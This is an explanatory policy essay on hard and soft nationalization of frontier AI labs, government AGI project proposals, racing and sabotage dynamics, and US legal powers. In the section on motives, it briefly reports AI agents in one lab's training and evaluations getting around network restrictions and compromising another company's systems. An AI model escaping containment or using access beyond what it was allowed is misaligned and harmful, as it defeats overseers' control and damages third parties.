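# Hard and soft nationalization of frontier AI development

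## What it means to nationalize an AI company

Nationalization usually means that a government takes over a private company or a whole industry. The United States has done this more than once. It took over the railways during the First World War, as the foreign-policy think tank FPRI (2025) recounts, and in the 1970s it combined several bankrupt freight lines into a federally owned company. The question now is whether to nationalize frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of private companies build.

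Under hard nationalization, the state owns frontier AI development or runs it directly. Under soft nationalization, the companies stay in private hands, but the state increasingly controls what they do through security rules, contracts, shareholdings and similar means. The US government had not seized an AI company by December 2026, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published that June, describes soft nationalization as already under way.

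### What there is to take

A government might want a frontier AI company's model weights, computing power, staff, and the staff's know-how, some of which are much easier to seize than others.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored as a file, and whoever has a copy can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can travel around the world within hours. A state that can enter the company's premises can take custody of the weights fairly easily, but making sure that nobody else has a copy is harder.

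Frontier AI companies mostly run on computing power, or compute, that other companies own. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts at least $542 billion of commitments for future compute and infrastructure. The main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and SpaceX has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion,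 which is about the total if the SpaceX deals and a new $125.2 billion set of data-centre leases are added to Forlini's count. Anthropic will be a tenant even in the data centres it plans to set up for itself. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore take on its enormous lease commitments, while other companies would still own the chips.

Staff and know-how are even harder to nationalize. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, argues that labs have no dependable recipe for a leading model. Success depends on luck, judgement calls under time pressure and a few researchers who cannot replace one another. California has no non-compete agreements to keep them from leaving, and many are rich enough not to care about the next million dollars. Meta hired top researchers on pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and had still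 not caught up when jhallard wrote. On this view, a model that officials force out of an unwilling lab falls behind the frontier within about three months.

That argument comes from an insider and relies on an invented escalation, and one trend weakens it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. If know-how moves from employees into the model weights, a state that takes the weights gains more and loses less from a staff walkout.

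jhallard lists only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI" as the companies in question, and puts the American labs about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in the lead that June, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By November Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

### Why states want control

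Private companies developed frontier AI before governments did, so governments that want control over it have to acquire that control afterwards. Nuclear weapons did not raise the question of nationalization in the same form, because the state ran the work from the beginning.

The most obvious motive is security. The Cairo Review lists cyber operations, biological risk, intelligence and military planning among the things that frontier systems could change. It also points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organizations, and the US National Security Agency reportedly used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. By restricting its own model this way, Anthropic has come close to conceding that such models are not ordinary products.

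Fear of losing control of AI systems is another reason to consider nationalization. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems. In September, the heads of the largest labs said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes both episodes but does not call for a state takeover. Still, if no company can slow the others down, a government is an obvious candidate to do it.

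Another motive is money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stock tax that would give the public equity in AI companies, and Alex Karp, head of the defence-software company Palantir, warned his peers in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) adds a motive that applies well beyond Washington: no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend wholly on private or foreign AI infrastructure.

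Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect these pressures to overcome a hands-off policy. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned about human extinction from AI. They have found no credible story in which light regulation stays stable once AI matters militarily and economically. They also rate a national project's risks of war and authoritarian lock-in as high.

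### The definitions, and thirteen sets of levers

The vocabulary of "soft nationalization" for AI comes largely from Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who set it out in August 2024. They were responding to people who pictured a new Manhattan Project, among them Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted a single government project. Cheng and Katzke define total nationalization as a government turning a private industry or organization into a public asset that it fully owns and controls. They define soft nationalization as a government using a wide range of policy levers to increase its control over an industry's direction, impact and applications. Soft nationalization can achieve a government's main goals without full ownership.

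"Hard nationalization" is slightly broader than "total nationalization". It also covers cases where a government builds its own AI programme while AI companies keep operating, or runs a company without buying it.

A lever is a tool a government uses to gain control. Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen sets of levers under four headings, and the options in most sets range from mild to drastic.

| Family | Sets of levers | Mildest to strongest | A precedent |
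|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight; a role in management; joint projects | Monitoring, up to state-appointed executives or one national AI agency | War Industries Board, First World War |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and compute | Reports on large training runs, up to a research ban or state-owned computing clusters | Federal approval of new medicines |
| Security | Rules on personnel, secrecy of research, cybersecurity and containment | Background checks, up to state allocation of researchers to jobs | Travel limits on Manhattan Project scientists |
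| Finance | Shareholdings; special profit and tax rules | A minority stake, up to a complete buyout | Conrail, 1976 |

The precedents show how much forms of nationalization differ. The War Industries Board allocated raw materials and standardized production for the war effort but left factories in private hands. Conrail was a federal company that took over collapsed railways in the American Northeast and was privatized in 1987, as Contrary Research describes. Neither is much like taking over a fast-growing company in peacetime.

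The table also shows a weakness in the concept of soft nationalization. The strongest options listed, a complete buyout and a merger of the labs into a federal agency, are hard nationalization by any definition, and the mildest are barely nationalization. When a reader objected that government contracts and some forms of oversight did not deserve the name, Cheng and Katzke's side agreed that "soft nationalization" was a poor label for many individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight. The term describes a package of levers, or a trend toward greater government control, better than it describes any single measure.

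### Owning a company and deciding for it

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how the leading AI companies have already separated ownership from control in their share structures. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and casts 61% of the votes. A nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI and appoints the entire board. Anthropic goes furthest, with two special shares that carry no claim on the company's economic value. One will let a trust appoint a majority of its directors, and the other will give a company belonging to the founders 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders will run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

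The number of shares a government holds in Anthropic is a poor measure of whether it controls the company. It could buy nearly all of Anthropic's economic value without gaining any say in its decisions, or control all of them with two nominally worthless shares.

A better way is to ask who makes particular decisions. The Cairo Review suggests looking at custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. In plainer terms there are four decision rights:

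- Custody: who holds the weights, and who can copy, move or delete them.
- Release: who decides whether and when a model goes out to the public.
- Access: which users may run a model and which may not, including agencies that want it early and foreigners whom the state wants to shut out.
- Override: whose word is final when the company's own rules forbid something that the government wants to do.

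In late 2026 the companies held custody of the weights, although these often ran on cloud providers' machines. The other rights were less settled. During 2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a public model, Fable 5, after a warning that reportedly came from Amazon's cloud business. The Cairo Review takes the episode as proof that nobody knew who had the authority to decide. The fight over override was more open. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

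### Five hard cases

A research grant from a federal agency to an AI company is not nationalization of any kind, because it leaves all four rights where they were. The company can take the grant, finish the work and never apply again. The grant could become a step towards nationalization if the company came to need the money so much that it could not refuse the agency anything.

A defence contractor is harder to classify. Lockheed Martin has private shareholders and a private board, but its largest customer is the US government, which sets the specifications for what it builds and must approve its arms exports. Lockheed has no say over where an air force flies its jets. The state therefore holds the decision rights over access to the weapons and has the final say on their use without owning the company, which is a mature form of soft nationalization. The Cairo Review argues that frontier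 AI is heading for something similar, with private ownership, security clearances, classified work and government priority in a crisis. One large difference is that AI companies also sell to businesses and the public, so Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms and carry on trading, which a contractor dependent on one buyer could not do.

Cheng and Katzke offer resident inspectors at nuclear plants as a model for permanent government liaisons inside AI labs. These inspectors work on site and report what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check from the authority to stop, and inspectors have only the ability to check. The regulatory commission that licenses the plant can stop it, acting under safety rules that apply to every operator. This is strict regulation rather than nationalization, because the utility still owns the reactor, runs it and sells the electricity.

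The definitions work least well for the 2008 conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that stand behind much of American mortgage lending. During the financial crisis, the Federal Housing Finance Agency put both into conservatorship, a legal status in which a public official takes over the running of a company without buying it. The companies kept their private shareholders. According to Contrary Research, they were still in conservatorship in 2025, and Steers Center's *The Ghost of Nightmare Past, Present, and Future* describes them as having spent more than fifteen years in a "liminal state". The agency's control went so far that its director announced, as a chief executive would, that the companies were considering equity stakes in other firms, according to the Cato Institute.

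Cheng and Katzke list the conservatorships as precedents for two soft levers, government seats on a board and government approval of executives. They classify them as soft because the state did not take full ownership. But conservatorship counts as hard nationalization if we judge by decision rights, because the state directly runs the company. An agency that put OpenAI into conservatorship could hold the weights, set release dates and rewrite the usage rules without buying any shares. The length of the arrangement also matters, because officials who take control in an emergency may find no convenient moment to give it back.

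Conversely, a state could own a company outright and leave it alone. Real examples are less hands-off than they first appear. A Honeywell subsidiary manages Sandia National Laboratories for the US Department of Energy, according to the acknowledgements in *AI Sovereignty* (2026). The operator is private, but it works under a government contract for a government nuclear agency. A passive owner would be closer to what Kalash recommends for small public stakes, where a separate fund holds the shares and its votes are capped or suspended. Whether full but passive ownership counts as hard nationalization depends on which shares the state has. If it held all of Anthropic's ordinary stock and none of the control shares, it would only be an investor. If it also held the control shares but chose not to use them, that would be hard nationalization, because a later president could use those powers without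 any seizure or lawsuit.

### Where regulation ends

A workable rule is that under regulation, the government tells every company in advance what it must do and leaves the decisions to the company. Soft nationalization begins when officials make one or more of the four decisions themselves, for a particular company and at their own discretion. If a developer has met every published requirement and an official can still block the release, pick the customers or order a use that the company forbids, the government has gone beyond regulation.

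The Food and Drug Administration decides whether each new drug can be released, yet few people would say that the United States has nationalized its drug companies. But the agency judges drugs against criteria set in law, and it does not take custody of formulas or requisition drugs for purposes their makers reject. A similar licensing system for AI models would be heavy regulation. It would go beyond regulation if the government could veto releases without a published test, or if it also took custody of the models and could override the company's objections to how they are used. Reasonable people will disagree about how to classify the many arrangements in between.

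These writers disagree partly because they define nationalization differently. Hanna, in a history of American nationalization for the Democracy Collaborative, defines it as "bringing previously privately controlled assets under public authority", so public control is enough. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines nationalization by ownership and money. He calls outright government ownership hard nationalization, and equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships soft nationalization. By his definition, the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel counts as nationalization, but a secret order to delay a model might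 not.

An ownership test seems the weaker one for AI. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese state can steer its private labs through security reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, so it has little need to seize them. A test based only on who owns the shares would class those labs as more or less free. Kalash's list, by contrast, is too broad, because it includes subsidies and export controls that most large industries already live with.

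The word "nationalization" can also make people oppose a policy they would otherwise accept, such as government monitoring of AI labs. Companies that dislike a rule therefore have a strong incentive to call it nationalization.

### Who can say no

The choice between these arrangements matters largely because each affects the people who could resist if whoever controls the AI misused it. A check is any person or institution able to expose, delay or stop an abuse of power. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to help, and they must be held accountable if they fail to. Few of the checks below meet this standard alone.

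- Rival developers give customers, staff and governments somewhere else to go, and keep any one organization from having the only frontier model.
- Courts can strike down an order or uphold it. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic against the supply-chain risk designation, and in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation.
- The legislature writes the laws and budgets that state control needs. Porcaro expects shareholders facing a seizure to argue that the president had to get approval from Congress first.
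- Company rules on use, such as Anthropic's two refusals, can block an application that the law permits.
- Staff can refuse, slow down, resign or speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives".
- Shareholders and boards can replace executives or go to court, although at Anthropic and OpenAI most ordinary investors have little say.
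- The press and outside researchers can find things out and publish them. At most labs, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, an outsider can warn but cannot stop anything.
- Allied states can object or take their business elsewhere, but those without labs of their own depend on a host government that may withdraw access, a problem at the centre of *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

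## Proposals for a government AGI project

A government AGI project is a single state-led programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some advocates want it to also build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Such a project would be hard nationalization on the largest scale, and its proponents usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

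### How the Manhattan Project worked

The US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. He answered to a small committee of scientists and officers, and through it to the secretary of war and President Roosevelt. The government owned the sites and plants, but contractors built and operated most of them. DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, for a fee of one dollar above its costs. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb. The effort cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

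The state therefore owned and directed the project, while private organizations did much of the work. This was hard nationalization, although the state did not take over those organizations.

### The main designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the comparison between a government AGI project and the Manhattan Project in June 2024 with *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission only advises Congress, so the recommendation was not binding.

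*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is much more detailed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the national-security consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year researching it and interviewed over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers.

| | Manhattan Project | *Situational Awareness* | The commission | Harris and Harris |
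|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Federal government | Joint venture of government, AI labs and cloud companies | Not named | Public-private partnership |
| Command | Army, under General Groves | Government chain of command, with Senate-confirmed officials | Not named | Energy Department supervises but does not run daily work |
| Staff and computers | Secret sites, mainly in three states | Secure site for a few hundred researchers; computing cluster in the US | Not named | New data centre far from cities |
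| Private companies | Build and run plants under contract | Merge, more or less voluntarily | Receive multiyear contracts | Supply the expertise and may merge |
| Money | Congress | Congress, in the trillions | Congress, no sum given | Investors pay for AI progress; government pays for security, control and oversight |

Two academic designs each address part of the problem. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and works out the safeguards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies.

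### What would happen to the companies

Aschenbrenner thinks the Defense Department's relationship with the labs might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not expect soldiers to seize them. Labs and cloud companies would enter a joint venture with the government, and the labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He points out that companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so companies would have an unusually large role in his project for one that builds a weapon of mass destruction. It would still be hard nationalization in terms of decision rights, because the government would have final say over who could use the models and for what. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian products, much as Boeing used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

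The commission's recommendation is much closer to soft nationalization, despite the name. The commission asks Congress for authority and money for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating" for items that the AI industry needs. DX is the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for ranking orders, and a supplier has to fill a DX order before lower-rated military orders and ordinary commercial ones. An AI company could get chips and generators sooner while keeping its owners, its weights and its customers. In the same list of recommendations, the commission is more interventionist about quantum technology and wants the government itself to "vertically integrate" in development and commercialization.

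A single project would also need a way to deal with developers who refused to join. Barnett and Scher expect a successful national project to absorb friendly AI projects and block hostile ones. Belfield would use the supply of advanced chips as the incentive to join. The project would start with an agreed pilot, increase investment as the pilot produced results, and only then bring in the remaining projects. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industrial production, might let the president claim so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would in effect ban private frontier development without the government buying any company, although she notes that lawyers dispute whether it would work.

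Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the public to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, answers readers who had mistaken an earlier column for a call to rescue the industry. He considers this a matter of sovereignty, proposes using the Defense Production Act, and wants the American left to become comfortable with confiscating industries. He objects mainly that a few untrustworthy executives control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He cites a bill promoted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not legalize harm below it, but the threshold does show how much discretion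 the bill would leave to the company.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the two labs if they fail financially. Schneier and Sanders observe that the founders of both labs set out to protect society from corporate AI, but the labs became corporations that guard the value of their investors' shares. Like Ackerman, they object to private ownership itself, whereas Aschenbrenner and the Harrises mostly want to beat China and are content to let private investors profit.

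### Who would command, and from where

Officials from dozens of agencies persuaded Harris and Harris that if one department had to oversee the project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which runs supercomputers and has expertise in infrastructure, security and nuclear nonproliferation. The intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would support the department. But most of the specialists, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick bets on people and equipment. The Harrises would therefore limit officials to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

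They also want overseers to talk directly to the technical staff. People in both the labs and the government told them privately that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials hear.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most concrete account of who could stop the work. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of a new model or wider permissions for an existing one. The project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe before each new stage. Both junior staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence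 to the president, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

The Harrises want a new data centre in the middle of the country, well away from cities. They report that several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could be made secure enough and have tentatively concluded that it could not. Intelligence specialists also advised against spreading the computers across several states, because spies could attack the links between them. The Harrises also describe a $20,000 physical attack that could disable a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, and a fix that would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

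### Who would pay

*Situational Awareness* describes a future in which Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the AI labs merge. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), neither had happened by May 2026.

Harris and Harris consider full public funding unrealistic. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of annual federal discretionary spending. A secure project would cost significantly more. They expect that Congress would pay for all of it only after AI had shown abilities plainly comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, when it would be too late to build securely.

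The Harrises would keep private investors interested by giving them a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. If labs merged, the project could divide the revenue according to each company's market value at the time. The government would pay for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The obvious weakness is that investors with a claim on sales would push for early and wide release. The Harrises also admit that dividing revenue this way creates a real risk that the companies will capture their regulator.

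### Where the comparison breaks down

A government AGI project would have to buy out an industry, break contracts with millions of customers and persuade investors to accept a lower return. Groves had to do none of this for the Manhattan Project. An AGI project would also have rivals from the start. Unhappy AI researchers could join a competitor or a foreign lab unless the state closed those down or restricted travel, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had few other places to build a bomb.

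Secrecy would be harder as well. The wartime sites were large but remote, and Soviet spies still obtained key information from them. Everyone the Harrises asked, from intelligence officials to energy experts, agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to hide from China.

The goal is also less clear than the Manhattan Project's, because there is no agreed test for AGI as there was for a bomb. An AGI system that acts on its own might also do things its owners never ordered, whereas people decide when to use a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to be able to abandon AGI if researchers find they cannot make it safe, whereas Groves had no comparable reason to stop.

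### How much computing power it could assemble

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a government AGI project could be. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private computing power, and spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo moon programme (0.8%) did at its peak. In 2025, those shares equalled about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

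Berg and Ho first took the Apollo figure for three years, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. If the project ran all of the resulting chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. They also projected Nvidia's chip sales forward, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

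The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, compared with New York City's average of 5.7, but developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027. Berg and Ho were more concerned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that engineers could not easily speed up the trial runs needed before a very large training run.

Private spending on AI has since overtaken the Manhattan Project's rate of spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres on course for nearly $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US national income. A government that spent at the Manhattan Project's rate would now add relatively little money, and would contribute mainly by combining what the companies already have.

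The gain from pooling companies' chips may be smaller than it sounds. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Merging the three would have roughly doubled OpenAI's computing power, which was growing about fourfold each year, so the merger would have been worth about six months of ordinary growth. Berg and Ho estimated that a broader consolidation, which would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, would save about a year. Some of the companies' chips also serve paying customers, who would lose access if the project used them all for training.

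### Is the Genesis Mission a government AGI project?

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, whose urgency and ambition he compared to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific AI models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

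The Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific discovery and is not a government AGI project. The order does not merge the labs, pool their computers or give officials custody of their models. Of the three features in Berg and Ho's definition, the mission has only government initiative. It could still make a later AGI project easier. The Harrises found that the Energy Department had limited experience with the kind of supercomputer that trains modern AI, and the mission gives the department practice and working relationships with the labs.

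### The case for a single project

Advocates of a government project usually start with the risk that AI models will be stolen. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that model weights will become the top target of Chinese intelligence, and that no private company could withstand a full effort to steal them. He wants strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and government protection for the data centres. Harris and Harris think all the frontier labs have "almost certainly" been penetrated already. In an earlier investigation, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models, and one researcher mentioned a running joke that his lab was China's leading AI lab. These witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check much of what they said. Belfield offers firmer support from the research organization RAND, which has defined five levels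 of security for AI companies. In September 2024, no company met the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

All this supports heavy state involvement in security, but it does not show that the state must own or merge the labs. The Harrises themselves want excellent security at existing labs even if no government project goes ahead.

The safety argument for a single project is that competing companies cannot slow down without falling behind, whereas a project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run for three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions and that they require a chain of command.

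Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the government might do the job badly. The Manhattan Project itself started slowly. After Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle safety competently, but he trusts startups less.

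The third argument is that a single project could help the United States win the race with China by bringing together the best scientists and all the available chips. The Harrises add that the United States would also have to slow China down, so their project would include offensive operations against Chinese AI from its first day. They considered cooperation with China, but no security professional they interviewed took it seriously, and the technology to verify an agreement without trusting the other side was years away.

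The evidence that America needed an emergency programme was thin when the commission recommended one. The commission's key findings were that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that together with like-minded countries it held an advantage in advanced chips. The same chapter lists the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's weaknesses. A large American state programme might have some of the same inefficiencies.

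### The case against racing

Corin Katzke, who helped to define soft nationalization, is also one of the main critics of an AGI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of the advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The two then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

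If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Better security does not solve this, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing the project's work have more reason to attack it.

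Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without much risk of war, and reject them all. If its rivals didn't realize what superintelligence could do, there would be no race. It could not hide its progress, because the project would be too big. If its rivals believed they could win, the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage large enough to defeat every other military would probably require very sudden progress, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of the system. They also argue that even a successful project would give very few people enormous power at home.

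Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma behind the usual reply that a race is inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even if everyone would be better off without a race. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0.

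With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. But the result depends heavily on the payoff from winning alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, a state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and racing is always the better choice. Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about this payoff. He expects a winning America to be able to stabilize the world, while they expect victory to bring a serious risk of war, loss of control or the end of liberal democracy.

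Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state may race to build superintelligence even when it fears human extinction. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. Inspections that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, which is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification.

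### Sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another through "mutual assured AI malfunction". A government that saw a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first by covert means such as corrupting a training run, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. On this view, a giant American project in the desert would be provocative, easy to see and easy to hit.

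Harris and Harris explain why racing makes this threat worse. A state can fairly easily store a backup copy of its model weights safely, so it need not lose them if its data centre is destroyed. But a state in a race cannot wait for repairs, so it would have to move its work to a less secure site, where the attacker could steal the weights. If neither side were racing, the state could keep its copy locked away while it rebuilt.

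Supporters of a government AGI project fairly point out that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke theft and sabotage too, so avoiding a government project would not avoid the danger. An official project could still increase the danger, because it would declare the state's intentions openly and put the targets in fewer places.

Deterrence by sabotage also has critics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several views on it, including that of David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued that the scheme needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is that governments would have to see how far a rival had progressed and agree on how far was too far, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis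 over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### Would one project reduce racing and theft?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, compares a single Western project with several. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain competing labs, and teams inside a single project might still compete with each other. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look responsible.

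They could not tell whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse. Combined computing power might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. But bureaucracy might slow the project, or China might merge its own labs in response or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chips. A project that politicians had justified as a race against China would also be harder to stop at the critical moment.

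The effect on theft is unclear for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew bigger than the separate labs combined, it could have more employees and buildings for spies to exploit. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker states and criminals than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. They tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also note that the government could provide or require strong security at several competing labs, which would achieve some of the benefit without a merger.

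## The legal powers to seize or command a company

Under existing US law, a president acting alone can require AI companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders, demand information from them and offer them money. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can force a company to change its terms of use or its model. Taking ownership of a company would almost certainly require an act of Congress, as would forcing the labs to merge into a government AGI project.

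### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles remain. Congress let the other four expire in 1953, including the one with the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

| Part of the Act | Power | Possible use on AI |
|---|---|---|
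| Title I, priorities | Government orders go first | Agencies get model access or computing time before other customers |
| Title I, allocation | President distributes materials, services and facilities | Chips or data-centre capacity go to a chosen lab |
| Title II, expired | Requisition of property | Would have been the closest to outright seizure |
| Title III | Loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Government pays for new capacity |
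| Title VII | Information gathering and voluntary agreements | Developers report on training; labs coordinate |

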